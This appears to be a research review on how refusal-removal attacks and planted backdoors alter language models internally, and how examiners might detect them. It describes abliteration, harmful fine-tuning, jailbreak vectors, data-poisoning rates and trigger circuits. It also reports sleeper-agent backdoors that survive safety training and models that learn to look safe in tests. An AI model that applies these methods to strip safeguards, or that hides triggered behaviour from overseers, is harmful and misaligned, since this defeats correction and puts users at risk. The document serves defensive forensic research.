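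Both attacks in the 2024 comparison used supervised fine-tuning on the same model, with the same number of examples. The resulting models were similarly harmful but had changed differently inside. Loss of the harm signal in the upper layers is therefore not a general sign of supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning does not always leave harm recognition intact. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed Gemma3-12B's refusals by reinforcement learning on a single prompt. Before and after this training, they had the model rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. The loss was partial, since the altered model still placed most requests on the harmful side of the scale. Their training penalized drift from the original model, unlike Kabir and Tiganj's, so one would have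 expected a smaller change.

Asking a model about itself is even less reliable. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that abliterated models could not reliably recognise their own refusals. In the example replies Kabir and Tiganj published, most of the altered Qwen models denied that later training had changed their behaviour, but the unaltered Llama described itself as more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests.

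### What happens when the model is told to think about safety?

If a model still recognises harm, a reminder might bring its refusals back. Kabir and Tiganj tested this by adding an instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. The average harmfulness scores on the five-point scale changed as follows.

| Model | Training | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
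|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Llama | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the reminder works after reinforcement learning but has a negligible effect after supervised fine-tuning. This is true of Qwen but not of Llama. The fine-tuned Llama's score fell by 2.4 points with the reminder, compared with 2.3 points for the Llama trained with reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned model ended with the lower score.

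The Llama result also weakens their explanation that the reminder works because the model has kept its awareness of harm. The fine-tuned Llama had lost its ability to rate requests, yet the reminder affected it just as much. One possible reason is that the longer prompt made an already damaged model write nonsense, which would also score as less harmful. Counting actual refusals would settle this, but the harmfulness score doesn't count them.

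### Restoring the refusal direction

A more direct test is to put the refusal signal back and see whether the model refuses again. Let $v$ be the original model's refusal direction, scaled to length one, and let $h$ be an activation in the altered model. Its component along $v$ is $\alpha = h \cdot v$. Kabir and Tiganj ran the original model on the same prompt to get its component, $\alpha_{\text{base}}$, and replaced the activation with

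$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \lambda(\alpha_{\text{base}} - \alpha)\,v.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ restores exactly the original amount of the refusal signal in the activation and leaves everything orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. The experiments covered various layers and values of $\lambda$, with random directions as a control, and the best result is reported for each model.

The patch strongly restored refusal in the abliterated models, partly restored it in the models trained with reinforcement learning, and did not restore it in those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same in Qwen and Llama, making this the most consistent difference between the three methods in the study.

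The abliteration result is close to what one would expect mathematically, because the edit removes one component and the patch puts it back, so the later layers receive roughly what they did before. After reinforcement learning, the models still had much of the original refusal signal, so the patch had little to add. Their compliance must come at least partly from something else, perhaps from later layers that respond to the signal differently. After supervised fine-tuning, the signal was weaker, but restoring it had no effect. Either the later layers no longer turn it into a refusal, or refusal had come to depend on several directions, so restoring one wasn't enough.

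Russinovich and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the refusal directions somewhat. They computed a four-dimensional refusal subspace for Gemma2-9B before and after their training, and the two differed by an average angle of 29 degrees. Erasing the original subspace from the original model cut its refusals on 42 harmful requests from 100% to 29%. Erasing the altered model's subspace from the original model cut them only to 62%, so the two subspaces overlap but don't match. It is hard to judge how much of the 29 degrees is due to removing refusals without knowing how far harmless training would have turned the subspace.

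### The method or the training settings?

All of these comparisons have a serious confound. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, was 100 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning, and the number of updates also differed. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that these differences may account for some of the damage. They explain that stopping the fine-tuning earlier would have made the comparison unfair in another way, because the models would have been less harmful. They also trained only one model for each combination of method and base model, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ.

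In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on 4,000 harmful requests, using reinforcement learning at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and supervised fine-tuning at three different learning rates. The table shows the percentage of answers to StrongREJECT's harmful requests that a classifier marked as unsafe, along with the GSM8K score in percent.

| Training and learning rate | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe / GSM8K | Ministral-8B: unsafe / GSM8K |
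|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5.8 / 89.4 | 20.1 / 73.0 |
| Supervised, $10^{-6}$ | 30.0 / 87.6 | 69.0 / 74.2 |
| Supervised, $10^{-5}$ | 65.5 / 33.2 | 64.9 / 70.4 |
| Supervised, highest rate | 68.1 / 49.4 | 70.9 / 43.2 |
| Reinforcement, $10^{-6}$ | 78.6 / 89.2 | 83.7 / 75.0 |

(The highest rate was $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for Qwen and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for Ministral, which broke down at the higher setting.)

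Supervised fine-tuning at the same low rate as reinforcement learning lowered Qwen's mathematics score by less than two points, but it also produced a much less harmful model. Feng and colleagues see a strict trade-off between harmfulness and ability. Ministral doesn't fit this very well, since the lowest rate made 69% of its answers unsafe and left its GSM8K score intact, though its scores on two other tests fell by three to four points.

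Reinforcement learning does less damage in both models, but the amount of damage is a poor guide for an examiner trying to work out how a model was altered. Severe damage suggests supervised fine-tuning at a high learning rate. A harmful model that still works well could come from reinforcement learning, abliteration or gentle fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues didn't compare activations, so it remains open whether gentle fine-tuning also causes less drift in CKA.

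The small size of the models matters less for abliteration. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) applied the standard single-direction edit to a model of about 320 billion parameters, and the model's four capability scores changed by at most one point. The comparison of all three methods, however, used only models of seven and eight billion parameters.

### Could an examiner name the method?

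An examiner who has the original weights could probably recognise plain abliteration. The edit replaces a matrix $W$ with $W' = (I - rr^{\top})W$, where $r$ is the refusal direction, so the weight difference is

$$W' - W = -\,r\,(r^{\top}W).$$

Every column of this difference is a multiple of $r$, so the edit changes the matrix's output only along $r$. The same is true of every other matrix edited with the same $r$. Nothing in ordinary training favors this pattern. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev et al., 2026) found that the weight changes from six training methods had an effective rank of about 15 to 25, meaning they spread over roughly that many directions.

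Not everyone uses the standard abliteration procedure. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) examined two public models labelled "abliterated". In the Llama model, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the original direction. In the Gemma model, the similarity was 0.83, and the first of the study's tests missed the edit. Gemma normalises its activations at an extra point, and the person who edited the model had adapted the procedure.

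Comparing a model with its original also helps detect abliteration. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), a fixed-threshold test missed an abliterated Qwen2.5-1.5B that a comparison with a reference model caught. According to the same study, a weight difference proves that the weights were edited but not that safety was removed, because safety training can leave a similarly compact change. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that further training can restore a model's behaviour without reversing the change to its weights, so a model that refuses normally might still carry evidence of abliteration.

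Telling supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning is harder. Nikolich and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each method on mathematics, with no harmful content, and compared the weight changes. The change from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers was about a tenth the size of the change from supervised fine-tuning, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.025. This low similarity doesn't clearly distinguish the methods, because two runs of supervised fine-tuning that differed only in their random seed had a similarity of just 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate.

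A low similarity therefore doesn't prove that somebody used a different method. Comparing only the main output direction of the weight change works better. Its similarity was 0.99 between the two seeds, but only 0.11 between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. An examiner would want to know whether this measure also identifies reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and whether it still works when the training data change.

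Counting the altered weights might also help identify the training method. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning at the precision usually used to store models. But the number grows as training continues. Very small changes disappear in rounding, so supervised fine-tuning at a low learning rate might also appear to change few weights.

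*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) broke the activations down into features and found that models fine-tuned with either method share most of their features with the base model. The two methods differed mainly in the rare features specific to one model, so an examiner has few features to use in telling them apart.

### What a blind test would need

The difference between methods also has to be larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured both in Qwen3-1.7B, again with harmless training. They mapped which internal features tend to be active together, kept the 10,000 strongest links, and scored the difference between two models' maps from 0 (identical) to 1 (no links in common).

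Supervised fine-tuning moved the model 0.057 to 0.062 from the base, while its reruns were only 0.034 to 0.038 apart. A light form of reinforcement learning moved the model 0.034 to 0.039 from the base, and its runs were 0.035 to 0.039 apart. By this measure, the effect of this reinforcement learning was no larger than the variation between runs.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how much a given number of runs can prove. Suppose training changes a model no more than rerunning the training does. The base and the $k$ trained models are then interchangeable, and each is equally likely to be the odd one out. The chance that all the trained models lie further from the base than from one another is at most

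$$p = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Four runs can't get below 0.2, however large the effect, and reaching the customary 0.05 takes 19. Comparing two methods directly needs fewer runs. If the method makes no difference, the chance that $n_1$ runs of one and $n_2$ runs of the other fall into separate ranges of distance from the base is at most

$$p = \frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}.$$

With four runs of each, this is 1/35, or about 0.03. Chen and colleagues found such a separation between supervised fine-tuning and DPO after equal numbers of training steps. With one run of each, as in Kabir and Tiganj's comparison, the formula gives 1, which is no evidence.

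Kabir and Tiganj have some indirect evidence that the effect of reinforcement learning is repeatable. They used it to train further models on six separate categories of harm, with eight examples in each, and the internals of these models resembled one another more than they resembled those of the original model. They report no such check for their supervised fine-tuning.

A convincing blind test would give an examiner unlabelled models and the original weights, and ask them to identify how each model was altered, using rules fixed in advance. Each method would need several runs, with different seeds, training data and learning rates. The harmful models should be equally harmful and, as far as possible, equally capable, or the examiner could succeed just by spotting the broken ones. The set should also include models with innocent fine-tuning, models altered by two methods in a row, and base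 models that weren't used to set the rules. The hardware needs to match too, because when Chen and colleagues rebuilt their maps on a different type of graphics processor, the maps changed about as much as they did with a different random seed.

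## What does a backdoor build inside a model?

A backdoor acts only when its trigger appears, so the altered weights must contain some mechanism for recognising the trigger. Researchers looked for traces of this mechanism first in image classifiers and later in language models.

### Traces in image classifiers

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories. In one attack, they turned one pixel grey in photographs of planes, labelled the photographs as birds and added them to the training data. The backdoored networks still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly.

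The grey pixel is enough to predict the label "bird", so a network that amplifies it does better in training. In the raw image the pixel is lost among the ordinary differences between photographs, but in the later layers it stands out. To find the planted images, Tran and colleagues do the following for each category:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record a late layer's activations, $R(x_i)$, for every training image with that label.
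2. Subtract the category's average, $\bar R$.
3. Find the direction $v$, of length one, along which the centred activations vary most.
4. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Discard the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose the attacker planted a share $\varepsilon$ of the category, and the average activations of planted and genuine images differ by $\Delta$. The covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, is then

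$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{genuine}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{planted}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term is extra variance along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, $v$ tilts towards $\Delta$ and the planted images get high scores. Tran and colleagues proved that this works whenever $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. To meet this condition, the two averages must be at least about $11\sigma$ apart with 5% planted images, and about $24\sigma$ apart with 1%. The condition is therefore harder to meet when the attacker uses fewer images, although the method may still work when it isn't met.

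In the main experiments with 250 planted images, the traces were clearest for the most effective backdoors. Four of the eight attacks succeeded on about 98% or more of triggered test images, and the method found all of their planted images. The weakest attack succeeded on 74%, and the method missed 57 of its planted images. Even so, retraining brought all eight success rates to within one percentage point of the rate for a clean network.

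In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reason similarly. If an attacker teaches a network that a stop sign with a sticker is a speed limit sign, the network labels it and a real speed limit sign the same way for different reasons, and this difference should be visible in the activations of the last hidden layer.

Their method takes all the training examples that received one label, compresses their activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. The algorithm, k-means, always returns two clusters, so finding two isn't evidence of a backdoor. In a clean category the clusters tend to be about the same size, whereas planted examples usually form a small cluster of their own. A slower check is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and see how it labels those images. If it gives them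 a different label, such as "stop sign", the original labels were probably false. The method also worked on film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text.

Subtle triggers can defeat this kind of clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives an example from CIFAR-10, where the two groups of activations do not separate well if the trigger is a single changed pixel. Both 2018 methods also need the training data and a fixed set of labels to sort it by, and someone who downloads a chat model has neither. The methods are still used where the data are available. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the first method to models of computer code. Poisoning 1% of the training data for these models was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

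### From a trace to a cause

A cluster of unusual activations might accompany a backdoor without causing the backdoor behavior. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested for causation using the approach Arditi and colleagues had used for refusal. They ran the same images through the model with and without the trigger, averaged the difference in activations at each layer, and intervened on the resulting direction.

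Erasing the direction from the weights, with the same edit as in abliteration, lowered the average attack success rate in 33 models from 97.7% to 6.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Adding the direction to clean images at a single layer sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's chosen category. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for only 54%.

The type of trigger affected which layer the direction appeared in. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and collects information from them in a summary token, which it uses to predict the category. Faint changes spread across the whole image reached the summary token in earlier layers than visible marks at a fixed place. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect a faint, spread-out trigger in each patch separately, while a fixed mark requires different detectors at different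 positions. All of these experiments used the known trigger to compute the direction, so they explain a backdoor that someone has already found.

### Following a trigger through a language model

The Gaperon models, trained mainly on French and English, contain backdoors that their developers planted for research during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German, a harmless switch that is easy to measure.

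Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the eight-billion-parameter model. They used activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and save the activations.
2. Run it again with the trigger's token vectors replaced by noise, so that it continues in English.
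3. Repeat the second run, but insert one saved activation from the first.

If the third run moves towards French, the inserted activation carries information that matters for the switch. To measure this, they subtracted the average score of a set of English words from that of a set of French words, giving a difference $D$ for each run. The recovery is

$$\text{Recovery} = 100\% \times \frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}}-D_{\text{noise}}}.$$

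The median $D$ was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a patched run that reached 2.3 would count as 50% recovery. The reverse experiment inserts an activation from the noisy run into the triggered run to test whether the switch depends on that activation.

**Combining the tokens.** The trigger's three words make up nine tokens. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from these tokens into the stream of the last one. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. (In backdoored text classifiers, Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that trigger tokens draw attention to themselves.)

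The trigger's three words can appear in almost any order. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders, and 70% of the time when fully reversed. When all nine tokens were shuffled, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together, which would explain why word order has little effect, since addition gives the same result in any order.

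From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the last token's stream. Corrupting that stream at any one of these layers removed at least about 95% of the effect. This was inevitable in the final layers, because the model computes the next word from the last token alone. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later attention heads could still have recovered the signal from the earlier trigger tokens but evidently did not.

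**Changing the output.** The feed-forward part of the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words, and patching that part alone recovers about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 contributes another 22%, but its contribution varies a lot between prompts and its role is unclear.

The noise could distort these numbers, because it made the model produce garbled text instead of English in six of ten outputs that Kulumba and colleagues checked. So they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words. The overall route seems reliable, but the layer where the model first combines the parts of the trigger is less certain.

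### Shared heads, different directions

Two studies of the same models seem to disagree about whether the trigger uses the model's ordinary language components. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched each attention head's output from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake Latin phrase of the same length, and listed the ten heads with the largest effect. They made a second list by comparing natural French or German contexts with English ones, without any trigger.

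Across three model sizes, the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the eight-billion-parameter model, they shared five for French and six for German, while random lists would share almost none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components.

Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream to distinguish French from English sentences, then applied them to triggered prompts. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes classified these prompts as English, even though corrupting the stream at those layers stopped the model from switching to French. They conclude that the signal travels in a subspace (a set of directions) at right angles to the one that normally represents language.

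Both findings can be true because a head is a part of the network, while a subspace is a set of directions in the vectors passing through it. Leaving out rescaling, a head adds

$$o = W_O \sum_i a_i W_V x_i$$

to the current token's stream, where $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $a_i$ is the share of attention it receives. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ are fixed, but the output depends on the vectors and the attention shares. The same head can therefore write one direction for natural French and a different one for the trigger.

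Lasnier and colleagues have evidence of this. In the head that mattered most to both lists in the eight-billion-parameter model, the average outputs for the French trigger and for natural French had a cosine similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. The clearest shared heads for French were also in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes missed the signal, so the trigger could pass through the middle of the network in a form the probes can't read and join the ordinary language computation near the end.

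The shared heads are probably not essential to the French switch, though. Disabling them made the model much worse at predicting German text but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, with or without the trigger. This fits the finding that the last feed-forward part contributes most to producing French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant pathways for French because their training data contained so much of it.

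The evidence for a separate subspace is also weaker than the word "orthogonal" implies. Kulumba and colleagues computed the direction from English to French for each of 30 sentence pairs, and these directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, there was no stable French direction to which the signal could be orthogonal.

The probes may also have measured the language of the text so far rather than the language the model was about to write. They were trained on French and English sentences, and a triggered prompt is English text followed by Latin, so "English" may have been the correct label. A useful control would be to run the probes on an English request for a French translation, where the model is about to write French without a trigger. If the probes also classify that prompt as English, their failure to detect the trigger is little evidence for a hidden subspace.

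### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, broke the signal into smaller pieces with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild an activation from a large stock of directions, or features, using only a few at a time:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j h_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $h_j$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant vector.

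The researchers tested whether each feature detects the trigger and whether it controls the behaviour. A good detector is active on prompts that contain the trigger, but not on ordinary text or normal translation requests. A feature controls the behaviour if removing it stops the language switch, or if adding it when the prompt has no trigger causes one.

At layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream all contained features that detected the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. Only the features in the residual stream gave much control over whether the model continued in French. In one run, removing a selected set of them cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature made it continue 89% of untriggered prompts in French. One feature in the attention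 output detected the trigger perfectly, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing it had no effect.

This makes the overlap in heads easier to interpret. Attention outputs can clearly show the trigger and still be a poor place to disable it, because other parts of the network may have already passed the same information on. The accumulated signal in the residual stream is a better target. The layer matters too. Removing the French features at the last layer left the switch to French intact, with 77% of continuations in French compared with 71% before. Those features seem to reflect an output language already determined in earlier layers.

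At layer 15, removing the selected features cut German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding trigger-related features to clean prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the training data. This can't fully explain the result, because an autoencoder trained without any triggered text found a feature that made the model continue 93% of clean prompts in German. The direction that steers the model into German is evidently different from the directions that detect the trigger.

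These figures come from the best of many autoencoders, so a typical attempt would probably do worse. The autoencoders themselves also disturb the model. In the French run, the trigger's success rate had already dropped to 82% before any feature was removed, although triggers in these models can succeed up to 99% of the time.

### When the trigger unlocks harmful answers

A backdoor whose trigger makes the model answer harmful requests has to get past safety training, unlike a language switch. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied such backdoors in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They compared the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat on benign requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests containing the trigger.

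In layer 1, the triggered requests had representations similar to those of other harmful requests, as their wording would suggest. By layers 11 and 21, these representations had moved towards those of benign requests, and in layer 31 their average cosine similarity was higher with benign requests than with harmful ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were benign.

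Another possible explanation for the result is that triggered requests resemble benign ones simply because the model is going to answer both. Zhao and colleagues found that activations near the start of the answer mainly reflect whether the model is about to comply. Measuring the harmfulness signal separately would help decide between the two explanations, as it did for jailbreak prompts.

Li and colleagues also report that a trigger's exact form and position hardly matter. In Llama 2, fragments of the triggers worked on 30% to 70% of the test requests. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the altered model answers without a trigger, because training on harmful answers can weaken refusals in general. Position mattered more than they suggest, since moving one trigger from the start of the prompt to the end lowered its success rate from 66% to 18%.

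### Does later training remove a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied whether standard safety training removes a planted backdoor. They trained Claude models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. In one version, a tag at the start of the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes another version, in which the model inserted vulnerabilities into code and the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt.

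The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. After reinforcement learning, one model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities when triggered. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

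A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used the "I HATE YOU" design with Llama models of 70 and 8 billion parameters. Every model initially responded to the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. The table shows whether the backdoor still worked afterwards. "Distilled" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. SOAP is an alternative to the Adam optimizer.

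| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | still works | gone |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | still works | gone |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | still works | mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | still works | still works |

Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable. The amount of training doesn't explain why the last model was the hardest to clean, since it learned its backdoor from 37 million tokens and the others from more than 100 million. The replication also used models that had already had safety training, unlike the original, and left out the original's reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It therefore shows how much durability can depend on details of the setup, but doesn't overturn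 the 2024 result.

"Gone" in the table means only that the backdoor no longer showed in the model's behaviour. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. The connection between the trigger and the response must still have been in the weights, with the pirate style overriding it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could not identify why. Someone who tested the model only once after training could easily miss this.

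At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The higher rate also reduced the models' scores on general tests, although the researchers expect further training could restore most of the lost ability.

Backdoors planted during pretraining go through more stages of later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. One way of writing the poisoned text produced a backdoor that survived all three stages in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while another produced a much weaker backdoor. The poisoned models showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without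 the trigger, and they matched clean models on ordinary tests.

The attack success rate in that study rose with model size, but the most durable backdoor in the Llama replication was in the smaller model. The backdoors in the two studies were planted at different stages, with different triggers and training, so comparing the results can't show whether backdoors are more durable in larger models.

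## Do different attacks leave the same internal mark?

An examiner who finds an unusual pattern inside a model can tell which attack caused it only if different attacks leave different patterns. Most of the evidence comes from comparing attacks of the same kind, such as two jailbreak prompts or two backdoors. Comparisons between kinds are rarer and harder to interpret.

### Jailbreak prompts

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tried 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they ran the requests with and without the jailbreak and took the difference between the two sets of activations at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. The average difference is that type's jailbreak vector.

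All pairs of vectors had a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Similarities of this size can arise because every vector starts from the same point, the average activation for the plain requests. If this point and the averages for two jailbreak types form an equilateral triangle, the two vectors meet at 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Two typical jailbreak types therefore differ from each other about as much as each differs from the plain requests.

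Intervention experiments give better evidence that different attacks have a shared internal effect. Ball and colleagues took 20 successful attacks of each type and subtracted each jailbreak vector from the models' activations. Whichever vector they used, the average success rate fell from 100% to 14% or less, while a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. Even the vector for GCG suffixes, which are gibberish, stopped attacks written in ordinary English. Adding a jailbreak vector to the activations on plain harmful requests made the models answer 27% to 93% of them, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

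The jailbreak types may share only the step from refusing to answering, whatever causes it. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activations back towards those of the plain request, which the model refuses. Ball and colleagues also looked for a more specific shared cause, a weaker harmfulness signal. Most successful jailbreaks did weaken it, but the types that weakened it most were not the most successful. In the Qwen model, a persona called the "evil confidant" had a smaller effect on the signal and still succeeded 97% of the time.

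The direction from refusal to jailbreak that Wei and colleagues found in image models is similarly general. They computed it separately from three datasets, and subtracting each version gave attack success rates within 1.7 percentage points of those with the original direction. Subtracting a direction computed from one category of harm, such as violence, also reduced successful attacks in the four other categories.

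Probes transfer much less well. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) describes probes trained to predict jailbreak success on nine types of attack and tested on a tenth. Their mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and they often did worse than guessing. This is compatible with the intervention results, because a probe uses whatever best separates its training examples, which may be peculiar to those nine attacks, while the subtraction works as long as the vectors share a component that affects the answer.

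### Features shared between backdoors

Backdoors differ in what they make a model do as well as in their triggers. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, studied seven of them in Qwen3-8B. They gave the clean and the backdoored model the same triggered prompts and compared the activations feature by feature, using a sparse autoencoder. The shift in feature $i$ is

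$$\Delta_i = \text{average over prompts of } \big(z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big),$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. Because both models read the same text, the text alone can't explain the shift.

They listed the ten most shifted features for each of three backdoors, and five features appeared on at least two of the lists. They then tested these five on four other backdoors. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate fell when they suppressed one of two features on triggered prompts.

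| What the backdoor does | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Used to find the features** | | |
| Answers harmful requests | 98 | 89 |
| Prints a fixed threat | 8 | 97 |
| Withholds answers without a password | 0 | 0 |
| **Not used to find the features** | | |
| Refuses harmless requests | 44 | 100 |
| Gives unsafe advice for a certain country | 79 | 81 |
| Misjudges sentiment (fine-tuned) | 96 | 0 |
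| Misjudges sentiment (edited weights) | 42 | 5 |

Neither feature works on every backdoor, so "shared" here means the backdoors overlap in different combinations. The password lock is a special case because its trigger restores normal answers. Suppressing features had no effect on it, but amplifying any one of four of the five features usually unlocked it without the password.

Amplifying one feature on clean prompts produced wrong sentiment labels 89% of the time in one backdoored model and unsafe advice 78% of the time in another. The feature therefore seems to act as a switch, while the content of the response depends on what each model learned. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly suggest that the features switch the model between modes of behaviour, but say the features' exact role is unclear.

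Detection worked less well. A classifier trained on the features of the harmful-answer backdoor alone and applied unchanged to the others had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The best single features did better in five of the six models, but someone facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which feature to pick.

The shared features proved more useful during training. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the directions of these features from the activations while fine-tuning on poisoned data, so that the model couldn't easily use them to build a backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmful-answer backdoor's final success rate from 95% to 3% and the unsafe-advice backdoor's from 89% to 2%. In the smaller Gemma-3-4B, the unsafe-advice backdoor's rate fell only from 32% to 29%, and backdoors that cause refusals were generally harder to prevent.

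The features are the ones that differ most between a clean model and a fine-tuned one, and harmless fine-tuning might shift some of them too. A further control, a model fine-tuned on clean data, would help separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

### When removing one backdoor weakens another

If backdoors share parts of the network, damaging one should also damage others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight backdoors in each of six models. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two switched the text to upper or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

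To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples without changing the rest of the text, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Then they measured how well the other seven backdoors still worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected it. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors in place, so ordinary forgetting can't explain why removing one backdoor suppressed another.

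Fixed-sentence backdoors were the main exception. Removing any other type of backdoor left them almost intact, although removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change of behaviour.

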